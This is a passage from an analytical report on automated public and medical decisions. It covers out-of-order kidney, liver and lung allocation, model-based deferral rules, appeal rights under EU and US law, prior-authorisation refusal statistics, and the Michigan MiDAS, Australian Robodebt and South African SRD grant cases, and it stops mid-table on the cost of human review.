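The usual justification for leaving the list is that it saves organs from going to waste. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, says these departures generally break its policies. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes advice from the federal health department that the legal exception for wastage allows transplant hospitals, not procurement organisations, to depart from the list. Hospitals may use the exception only when the organ would otherwise go to waste.

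### Growth, and a partial reversal

The share of all organs allocated out of order rose from about 1 per cent in 2019 to about 18 per cent in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025). Yu and colleagues counted 328 out-of-order kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 per cent of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors.

*Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a 15-year-old boy who was first in line for a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below him. It also reports that over five years, more than 1,200 people died after organisations skipped them when they were near the top of a list. Their doctors might have refused the organs but were never given the choice.

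Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the health secretary ordered OPTN in February 2025 to plan how its members would comply with the rules, and that the department launched a public dashboard of departures in August. The government also replaced monthly reviews of individual cases with the dashboard and automated reports on each organisation. The reviews had not led to meaningful action against rule-breaking, according to the *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* from HRSA, the agency that oversees OPTN.

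*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) has the newest detailed figures. The table groups kidneys by the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which runs from 0 to 100. Kidneys with higher scores are likely to fail sooner.

| KDPI | Out of order, November 2023 to October 2024 | Out of order, November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
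| 0–20 | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34 | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85 | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100 | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Departures became less common for every group except the worst kidneys, for which the argument about waste is strongest. Regulators would want roughly this pattern, but they were not responsible for all of it. At the end of October 2024, OPTN removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index, which moved many kidneys into different rows and changed who was first in line for them. The percentages are also based on a different total from Yu and colleagues' figures, so they do not continue the same series. In April 2026, the OPTN board heard that early data showed departures had fallen since 2025 (OPTN, 2026).

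### Two kidneys from one donor

If organisations depart from the official order mainly for poor-quality kidneys, comparing transplants made in and out of order will confuse the effect of the departure with the effect of organ quality. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by studying 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated in order and the other out of order. The two kidneys had the same KDPI because the donor's age and medical history were the same for both.

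Suppose a patient at place 30 accepts the first kidney, staff begin skipping people at place 100, and a patient at place 150 gets the second. The first kidney counts as in order and the second as out of order.

There were 97 such pairs in 2020, from 15 procurement organisations. By 2024 there were 1,698, from all 56. Organisations also left the list much sooner. The median place at which they first skipped someone fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. Researchers often call a kidney hard to place only after 100 refusals, so in many cases organisations left the list before the kidney met that definition. When they left before place 100, hospitals that had already refused the kidney were also less likely to have cited a problem with the donor or the organ.

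The second kidney went to the hospital that had just accepted the first in only 14 per cent of pairs, although that hospital had shown it would take an organ from this donor. Second kidneys that went to a different hospital travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same one. Out-of-order kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours on ice, compared with 19.4 for their partners. Yu and colleagues see these findings as evidence against the claim that open offers are efficient. They also suggest that a hospital that has accepted one imperfect kidney may not want to double its risk by taking the second.

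Recipients of the two kidneys did about equally well. After adjustment for differences such as age and diabetes, people who received the out-of-order kidney had a 16 per cent lower death rate, and their kidneys failed 13 per cent less often, but both differences could be due to chance. They had also spent less time on dialysis, which may have helped them, and the adjustment did not account for this.

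Equal survival means that the patients whom staff skipped missed a kidney about as good as the one someone near the top of the list had accepted. It does not refute the argument about waste, because defenders of that argument say the second kidney would otherwise have gone unused, not that it would work better in someone else.

One weakness of the design is that national records do not show whether one kidney had an injury or unusual blood vessels. The out-of-order kidney was the right one in 58 per cent of pairs, and right kidneys have a shorter vein, which can make surgery harder, so some of the second kidneys may have been less attractive than the first. The researchers stress that the first kidneys were accepted early, at a median place of 9. This is partly a result of the definition, because once staff leave the list at place 28, a kidney accepted later can no longer count as in order.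 Finally, the study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many second kidneys would have gone unused if staff had kept to the list.

### Did organisations move the kidneys at risk?

*Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Guan, Studnia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question by predicting which kidneys would go unused. The data covered 25,785 donors from 2022 and 2023, and 27.5 per cent of the kidneys recovered from them were never transplanted. The researchers trained their models on the first 18 months of the data and tested them on the last six.

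The most useful new information came from refusals. A hospital that refuses a kidney for one patient may have found a poor match, but one that refuses it for more than five patients at once probably considers the kidney itself unsuitable. Given one donor whose kidneys were used and one whose kidneys were not, a model that counted these multi-patient refusals up to the moment surgeons cut off the kidney's blood supply could tell which was which 90 per cent of the time. A model that had biopsy results from three hours later, but no refusals, was right 88 per cent of the time.

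| What happened to the donor's kidneys | Average KDPI | Average predicted risk of nonuse |
|---|---|---|
| All went to patients in order | 43 | 22% |
| At least one went to a patient out of order | 54 | 40% |
| None was used | 79 | 72% |

The index figures cover all donors, and the predicted risks cover the test period. Organisations tended to depart from the official order for kidneys that were harder to place, even among those with similar KDPI scores. But the average predicted risk for these kidneys was 40 per cent, much closer to the average for kidneys placed in order than to the average for unused ones. This suggests that many of them had a good chance of being accepted anyway.

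The model may underestimate that risk. It was trained on records that count a kidney placed out of order as used, so if leaving the list does rescue a certain type of kidney, the model will rate that type as fairly safe. The records also omit failed attempts, so when staff make an open offer and nobody accepts, the kidney appears only as unused. This is the selective labels problem again, and Guan and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether departures increase the number of transplants.

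### Livers and lungs

The liver figures resemble those for kidneys. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the out-of-order share rose from 5 to 18 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and that departures came progressively earlier. The share ranged from 2 to 39 per cent across organisations. If departures were rescuing many livers, organisations that left the list more often would be expected to have a higher donor yield, a measure of how many organs reach patients, but they did not. Hospitals that took more out-of-order livers did accept more offers in general, so organisations may at least be calling hospitals that are likely to accept.

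The evidence for allocating organs out of order is stronger for lungs. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 558 of 7,914 transplants (7.1 per cent) were out of order. These lungs tended to come from donors with poorer oxygen levels and to travel further, and they went to patients who were less likely to have needed intensive care or a ventilator before the transplant. After adjustment, the recipients had shorter hospital stays and less early rejection. Such a lung may suit a stronger patient, but sicker patients higher on the list lost the chance to receive it. Patient groups argued in a letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (February 2026) that the problem in lung allocation had largely resolved itself.

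### Who gained and who lost access

The paired kidneys also show who benefits when a hospital can choose the recipient.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |

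The difference in dialysis time arises partly because the list favours people who have waited longer, so those further down have usually waited less. The case for speed does not explain why the kidneys should go more often to men or to people with private insurance. However, the table compares two groups of recipients, not recipients with the people who were passed over, some of whom would have refused the kidney.

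Access also depends on the hospital. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports that out-of-order transplants are highly concentrated in a small number of centres. A conference study of liver transplants, covered by ConsultantLive, likewise found that certain centres consistently received organs over long distances. A patient whose hospital gets few open offers loses out even if the hospital would have accepted them.

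### Does leaving the list save organs?

Organisations are trying to solve a real problem. Ashlagi and Roth note that these organisations now recover many more kidneys of marginal quality and have to make more offers for each one. They may offer the same kidney to hundreds or even thousands of patients. Many kidneys that go unused in the United States would be transplanted in France, so refusal does not prove that a kidney is unusable.

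Incentives make the conflict worse. According to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026), the government is introducing grades for procurement organisations, based partly on how many organs reach patients, and a poor grade could close an organisation. Hospitals can get into trouble with regulators if a few more transplants fail, and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) says this makes some of them cautious about accepting offers. Procurement organisations therefore have a strong reason to place a kidney quickly and little reason to care which patient gets it.

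OPTN points out that nonuse and departures from the official order rose together. This is weak evidence against the practice, because a larger supply of marginal kidneys would increase both. The recent fall in departures is more informative. In figures from He and colleagues, out-of-order kidney transplants fell by 782 in a year. If each of them had used a kidney that would otherwise have gone unused, total transplants should have fallen by a similar number. Transplants from adult donors fell by only 155, and the share of recovered kidneys that were transplanted rose from 69.7 to 72.0 per cent. But procurement organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, and if they left the worst ones behind, the share would have risen without any improvement in placement.

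Some departures from the official order almost certainly save kidneys, but the evidence does not show how many. It is hard to believe that most of the departures made after only a few dozen places on the list were necessary.

### Turning discretion into a published rule

OPTN has been working on an official fast route for kidneys at risk. According to OPTN's minutes of May 2025, its kidney committee discussed a draft under which a kidney would qualify on any of several grounds, including six hours on ice. In August, OPTN (2025) recorded an objection that nobody could audit the rule because the system cannot establish how long a kidney had been on ice when staff first offered it out of order. By April 2026, OPTN's working group had criteria for kidneys and a definition of an "offer" that requires an electronic record, which would make failed attempts visible, but parts of the wider programme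 were paused or still in development.

Ashlagi and Roth propose an adaptive list, which the software would recompute after each refusal. The system now offers a kidney from a young donor to young patients first, even after a bad biopsy, and their surgeons refuse it one after another. With an adaptive list, the biopsy would change the order, and the next offer might go to an older patient who would benefit from a quick transplant. Staff would not skip anyone, because the rule would have changed the ranking.

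Another approach is to ask several hospitals at once and give the kidney to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. If each hospital takes an hour to answer and the tenth is the first to accept, asking five at a time cuts the wait from ten hours to two. Britain's fast-track scheme offers a kidney to every centre after a few refusals related to the organ, but Britain has 12 centres and the United States has more than 200. Large batches would waste the time of surgeons who accept a kidney and then lose it to a higher-ranked patient.

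Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, used a model to predict how many offers each kidney would need and set the batch size accordingly. According to the editorial *Enhancing kidney transplant outcomes through machine learning innovations*, their results suggest that this could cut placement time from 17.37 hours to 1.59 hours. The saving would be smaller if surgeons took longer to answer because they received many more offers.

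The most explicit rule comes from Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. Let p be the chance that a patient accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list has a cost of 1, and moving an easy one off it has a cost of β. The expected cost is then 1 − p for staying and β · p for leaving, so the kidney should stay if

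p ≥ 1/(1 + β).

The researchers set β at 0.5, which makes an unnecessary departure half as bad as a missed rescue and puts the threshold at two-thirds. A kidney with a 60 per cent chance would therefore leave the list, but it would stay if the two errors were equally bad, because the threshold would then be one-half. The choice of β is a judgement about fairness that data cannot settle, but publishing the value would at least let patients see and dispute it.

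Since nobody knows p exactly, two readable models each estimate a range for it. A model recommends an action only if its whole range falls on one side of the threshold. If the two recommendations conflict, or neither model makes one, the program leaves the decision to a person. In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, the program decided 93.5 per cent of cases and deferred the rest. A more complex model decided the deferred cases in place of a person, so the test did not measure how well human experts would handle them.

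The program was right about 80 per cent of the time overall. It was much less reliable when only one model made a confident prediction, and when that model was the single decision tree, it was right in 56.5 per cent of cases. The program flagged 70.1 per cent of the unused kidneys with a KDPI below 85, but it does not identify a recipient or where the kidney should go next.

Its error rates also imply that it would offer about 8,000 of the test kidneys, or 37 per cent, outside the official order, including about 2,400 that would have been accepted within 100 offers. A published rule can therefore produce more departures from the order than the discretion it replaces, unless its designers give more weight to the patients it skips.

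The rules also reflect surgeons' past habits. Under one rule, a kidney is offered outside the official order when a blood test suggests recent injury, even if it otherwise looks good, because hospitals have tended to refuse such kidneys. Recent studies suggest that many of them work well. An AI agent that compared the program's 113 rules with medical research recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for 8. Staff could check all 113 rules before the program handled any kidneys, which they cannot do with decisions made by telephone at night.

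## Appeals by affected people: the law, court cases and records

A patient whom staff skip on the kidney list may never hear about it, and so cannot object. People who lose a benefit or medical treatment see the result, and the law often lets them challenge it. Most of the software in this section compares a person's records with a rule to check whether they qualify for money or care. It works more like a score with a threshold than a priority list, and none of the software in this section computes a joint plan.

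### Changing the facts or challenging the decision

Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can contest it, or they can change their own circumstances to get a better result next time, which researchers call recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and contesting as backward-looking. For example, a rejected job applicant uses recourse by completing another internship, and contests the rejection by showing that the software overlooked an internship they had already done.

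Counterfactual explanations, covered earlier, are better suited to recourse than to appeals. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, she knows what to aim for but has no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should overturn a decision by the organisation's own standards. Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it lends if

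p(x) > t,

where x is the recorded facts about the applicant, p(x) is the model's estimate of her chance of repaying and t is the lowest chance the lender accepts. In an invented example, t is 80 per cent and the model gives the applicant 78 per cent. Three kinds of evidence could help her.

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| A recorded fact is wrong | The file shows a debt that she has paid off, and correcting it raises the estimate to 85 per cent |
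| Equally good models disagree | Another model, just as accurate and just as well justified, gives her 84 per cent |
| A fact the model ignores outweighs the rest | She has signed a contract for a much better-paid job |

Freiesleben and colleagues consider the neglected fact the strongest ground because it shows that the lender misjudged her. A wrong record or a conflicting model shows only that her facts did not justify the refusal. Ordinary explanations of a model give even weaker grounds. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, the model probably makes mistakes about people like her, but it may still be right about her.

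Disagreement between models is an awkward ground for appeal when places are limited. Many people just below a cut-off could find an equally good model that favours them, and there would not be enough places for them all. A lottery among these people might be fairer than giving the places to whoever appeals.

A claim about the past is also easier to contest than a prediction. Nobody can prove that they would repay a loan, but someone accused of working while claiming benefits can produce payslips. The benefit cases described below mostly concerned past income, which is partly why so much is known about how often the software was wrong.

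### Letting people test the software

A person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot tell whether it is correct. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes letting affected people enter altered facts and see whether the result changes, without requiring the organisation to reveal how the model works. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, with a limited number of tries.

Suppose an agency refuses a woman a grant because too much money reached her bank account last month. She could enter her deposits into the software again, leaving out the money her sister sent for school shoes. If the software then approved her, she would know that this deposit had caused the refusal, but she would still have to show that it was not income.

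Unlimited tests could help people copy the model or learn which lies work, so a limit makes sense. For higher-stakes decisions, Stewart suggests that licensed representatives run the tests. Testing a joint plan would be harder, partly because the answer might reveal something about the other households.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Of the 120 that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

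Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes get that far, so it does not show that evidence causes success. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the software, and those claimants probably had stronger cases to begin with. Six claims against online platforms failed despite full evidence because American law shields platforms from liability.

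### What a workable appeal needs

Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may know the reason but have no evidence to test it, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. The appeal body may have no clear standards, or may agree with the person but correct nothing.

| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Notice that reaches the person | The time limit passes before they know about the decision |
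| Specific reasons | They do not know which point to dispute |
| The data used | They cannot find the wrong entry |
| A deadline for the person and for the reviewer | Cases never close, or the organisation wins by delay |
| A reviewer who can consider new evidence and change the result | The reviewer repeats the original mistake |
| Payment or care in the meantime | The person suffers the harm before winning |

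Margaret Hvatum, a 70-year-old American with a weakened immune system, had taken the same medicine for more than a decade. When she changed insurers in January 2026, the new one refused to pay for it. She missed several weekly doses, developed an infection and spent a night in hospital, according to HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026). The insurer also refused to pay the hospital charges of more than $18,000. A successful appeal could still recover the money, but it would come too late to prevent the infection.

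Joint plans also need a rule for successful appeals, because if household A wins a place in town X, household B may lose that place without having had a say. An organisation could keep a few places free for successful appeals, but this lowers the total the plan can reach. It could instead give A priority in the next round, but this is of little use if A needs a home now.

### The rules in Europe

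Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as is often the case for public benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

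The word "solely" could exempt systems with the nominal reviewers described earlier, but the EU's Court of Justice has narrowed that exemption. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

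The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but no right to a new decision.

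An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as welfare and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so people are unlikely to get much use from it before those duties apply.

### The rules in the United States

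American governments must follow due process, a constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, before they take away a benefit that someone is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because the recipient may have nothing else to live on. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, a chance to appear in person and question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explains the result.

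Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Evidence of frequent mistakes in a program therefore strengthens the argument for a hearing, and the expense of hearings weakens it.

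A federal court applied these principles to software in 2016. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose it, claiming it was a trade secret. The judge found the formula so unreliable that it violated due process.

Private health insurers mostly fall under other laws. Many require prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that a doctor must get before treatment. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally and exercise independent judgement. These state laws generally do not cover Medicare or the many large employers that insure their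 own staff.

Medicare is the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, and more than half of its enrollees get it through private Medicare Advantage plans. A 2023 federal rule requires these plans to consider each patient's circumstances instead of using an algorithm that ignores them. The plans cannot refuse a claim using software alone, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026).

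A reviewer can satisfy many such rules by signing decisions without examining them closely. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 refusals prepared by a computer. Cigna disputed the report.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR in six states, covering a short list of treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud. Technology companies use AI to screen doctors' requests, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's rules. The doctor can then resubmit the request any number of times or discuss it with a clinician, but cannot formally appeal at this stage. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay, but patients may not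 want to risk the bill.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, and they supply the clinicians. WISeR guarantees a qualified reviewer, but that reviewer's employer has a financial stake in the result.

### Michigan: fraud findings without a person

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Sometimes it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through appeared to have been paid while claiming benefits.

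MiDAS then posted a short questionnaire to the person's online account. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in. If a person didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The state demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the appeal deadline had passed.

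The agency later reviewed the findings from the system's first two years.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Nearly half of the findings that involved a person were also wrong, so a person's involvement was poor protection against error. The table does not show that staff halved the error rate, because the cases that reached them may have been different from the start.

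The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and repaid about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their due process rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement after some victims had waited nearly nine years.

### Robodebt: successful appeals that changed nothing

Human review was largely nominal in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme's underlying mistake was similar to Michigan's. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. The tax office would record A$13,000 for the year. The scheme divided such totals by 26 and treated the person as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. It then required repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with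 payslips from years before.

Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher forum, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore. It cancelled or recalculated the individual debts and kept sending notices to other people.

The scheme ended only after a test case. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government refunded or cancelled these debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after a royal commission had revealed how much officials knew,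 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt met several of the requirements for a workable appeal, including a reviewer with the power to cancel a debt. But no rule required the agency to apply the result of a successful appeal to everyone in the same position.

### South Africa: an appeal that excluded new evidence

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. About 8 million people now receive R370 (roughly $20) a month. People must apply online. Software compares their details with government databases and uses data from their bank to check how much money they received. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month is refused.

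In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court in Pretoria found much of this unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since they still listed some people as taxpayers or students long after they had stopped being so. Officials had told applicants to correct the records themselves. Judge Leonard Twala replied that the databases belonged to the government, which had to keep them up to date.

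The bank check was fully automated and counted every deposit as income. Some applicants share an account with relatives, so money for one person could disqualify another. Twala defined income as money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes one-off gifts.

Refused applicants could appeal to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred any evidence they had not provided when they applied, and the online form had no room for most of it. One woman was refused over a deposit that was a loan for a funeral, and she could not send the tribunal the proof. The government's lawyers conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow. Applicants must also file a separate appeal for each month they are refused, according to Briefly News' *R370 monthly grant*.

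Judge Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, but concluded that the government was using the checks to limit spending. The judge also objected to giving officials unlimited discretion when bank and database information conflicted. On this reasoning, adding a person would not make the system lawful unless that person had rules to follow.

The court ordered the government to accept applications at its offices, and struck down both automated checks and the ban on new evidence. It also gave the government four months to produce a plan to raise the grant. The government had asked for about two years.

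The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. A lawyer for the grants agency said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*. The lawyer admitted that old data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have it corrected. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons' *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

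The argument about scale is serious, but it applies mainly to having a person check every application. A court could allow automatic approvals and require a person to review only disputed refusals. It could also require better data, which would help without adding reviewers.

### What reversal rates can and cannot show

Campaigners in the South African case said that a third of the database checks wrongly excluded people and that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If the figure for wrongful exclusions is even roughly right, the rejection rate cannot mean that 99 per cent of the refusals were correct. An appeal that relies on the same faulty information will usually reach the same result as the original decision.

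The pattern is reversed in American insurance, where patients rarely appeal but usually win when they do. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7 per cent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. These figures include all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

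| Refusals in 2024 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed, at least in part | 380,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 90,000 |
| Never appealed | 3,630,000 |

The reversal rate of about 80 per cent may differ from the error rate, the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people do not appeal at random. Doctors may put their effort into the strongest cases, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. On the other hand, some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can.

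Write a for the share of refusals that people appeal, v for the share of appeals that succeed and w for the share of the other refusals that would have been reversed on appeal. The share of all refusals that would not survive an appeal is

a · v + (1 − a) · w.

With the figures for 2024, this is 9.3 per cent plus 0.885 times w. It ranges from 9.3 per cent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was sound, to 97.8 per cent, if none was. The appeal records cannot narrow this range because they contain no information about w. This is similar to the selective labels problem, since we see appeal results only for people who appeal.

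Even a reversal does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer made a reasonable decision on incomplete information. Appeals also do not reveal wrongful approvals, because nobody has a reason to contest them.

A random sample of refusals avoids the bias that arises because only some people appeal. The US health department's inspector general had reviewers examine a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019, and found that 13 per cent of them met traditional Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below the 80 per cent of appealed refusals that are overturned, but it would still mean hundreds of thousands of such refusals a year if the rate were the same now. An agency that used software to refuse claims could draw a similar sample every month, with much less work than reviewing every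 case.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides newer figures, covering the largest insurers in 2025. The table also uses *Where prior authorization stands*, a summary by the trade publication Becker's.

| Type of plan, 2025 | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
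| Medicaid (for people on low incomes) run by private insurers | 14% | 47% |
| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The Medicare Advantage figures cover a different set of insurers and requests from the 2024 figures, so they do not show that refusals rose or that appeals became less successful. Results also vary widely between companies, and the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that patients in some plans won nine appeals out of ten. A rate that high may mean that the insurer refuses too many requests, asks for too little information at first or gives in easily, and each problem would need a different remedy.

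### Does human review give false security?

Ben Green, whose survey of 41 policies appeared at the start, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. If people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, these rules let governments adopt faulty or controversial software while appearing to have dealt with the danger. They also let the agency and the company that built the software blame the caseworker who was supposed to stop it when something goes wrong.

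Green proposes moving the main check from the individual operator to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight works, for example from an experiment with its own staff. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

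Robodebt supports much of this argument. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income might be unlawful without new legislation, but the scheme went ahead. A public review at that point might have stopped it before it sent any notices. Caseworkers could not have corrected the method by checking individual notices, and a successful appeal helped only the person who made it.

The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price defend individual review in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They argue that besides catching errors, a person can keep a service running when the software fails, explain a decision or treat someone with dignity. They agree with critics that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what that human is for, but they propose defining the job and giving the person the means to do it.

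Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that South Africa's grant checks misjudge people with informal livelihoods because no human reviews the context. For example, a street trader's bank deposits may be mostly money owed to suppliers. An appeal could reveal this about a particular trader in a way that public approval of the software would not.

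Green's evidence also applies less directly to appeals than to routine oversight. It mainly concerns operators who see a recommendation and must decide whether to trust it, often with no more information than the software had. In a good appeal, the affected person supplies new facts and the reviewer has a specific claim to check. This advantage disappears if the rules exclude new evidence, as South Africa's did.

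Appeals are limited by their reliance on people who may be ill, poor or unaware of the decision. Stewart accepts that individual rights cannot replace system-wide reform, but argues that letting people challenge decisions would expose defects that the organisation had missed. Somebody must look for patterns in the results for this to happen. For instance, an agency could be required to suspend a rule and recheck every similar case once a set number of appeals had succeeded on the same ground. Under such a requirement, Carney's decisions in 2017 could have halted Robodebt more than two years before it ended.

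## What human review costs compared with full automation

Human review takes reviewers' time and delays results. It also makes some results worse, as when merchants' overrides cut profit by 5.77 per cent at a car parts retailer. People with the same facts may get different results from different reviewers. Someone has to build the explanations and logs that reviewers use. A person who appeals has to gather evidence and may go without money or care until the case ends.

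Full automation avoids most of these costs, but the organisation pays for errors that nobody caught. After Robodebt, the Australian government paid or agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation, roughly A$1,350 for each of the 433,000 people affected. It also had to pay lawyers and the staff who processed the refunds. The debts it refunded or cancelled are not a cost in the same sense, because it had no right to that money.

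Staff make expensive mistakes too. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, underpaid claimants by an estimated £1.2 billion in one year through its own errors, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025). An organisation should therefore compare the software with how its own staff actually perform.

### A formula for the net value of review

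Let N be the number of cases, o the share that operators override, q the share of those overrides that are good, G the average gain from a good override, L the average loss from a bad one and c the cost of each review. Compared with full automation, the net value of review is

N × [o · (q · G − (1 − q) · L) − c].

The earlier condition for useful overrides compared only their gains and losses. This formula also includes the cost of reviewing every case, including those the operator does not override.

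Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions. Operators override 10 per cent of them, and 60 per cent of the overrides are good. A good override gains 500, a bad one loses 400, and each review costs 20. Suppose also that the agency can identify 300 cases that contain 80 of the 100 overrides, and that 60 per cent of those 80 are also good.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review only the 300 | Review only the other 700 |
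|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gain from good overrides | 30,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
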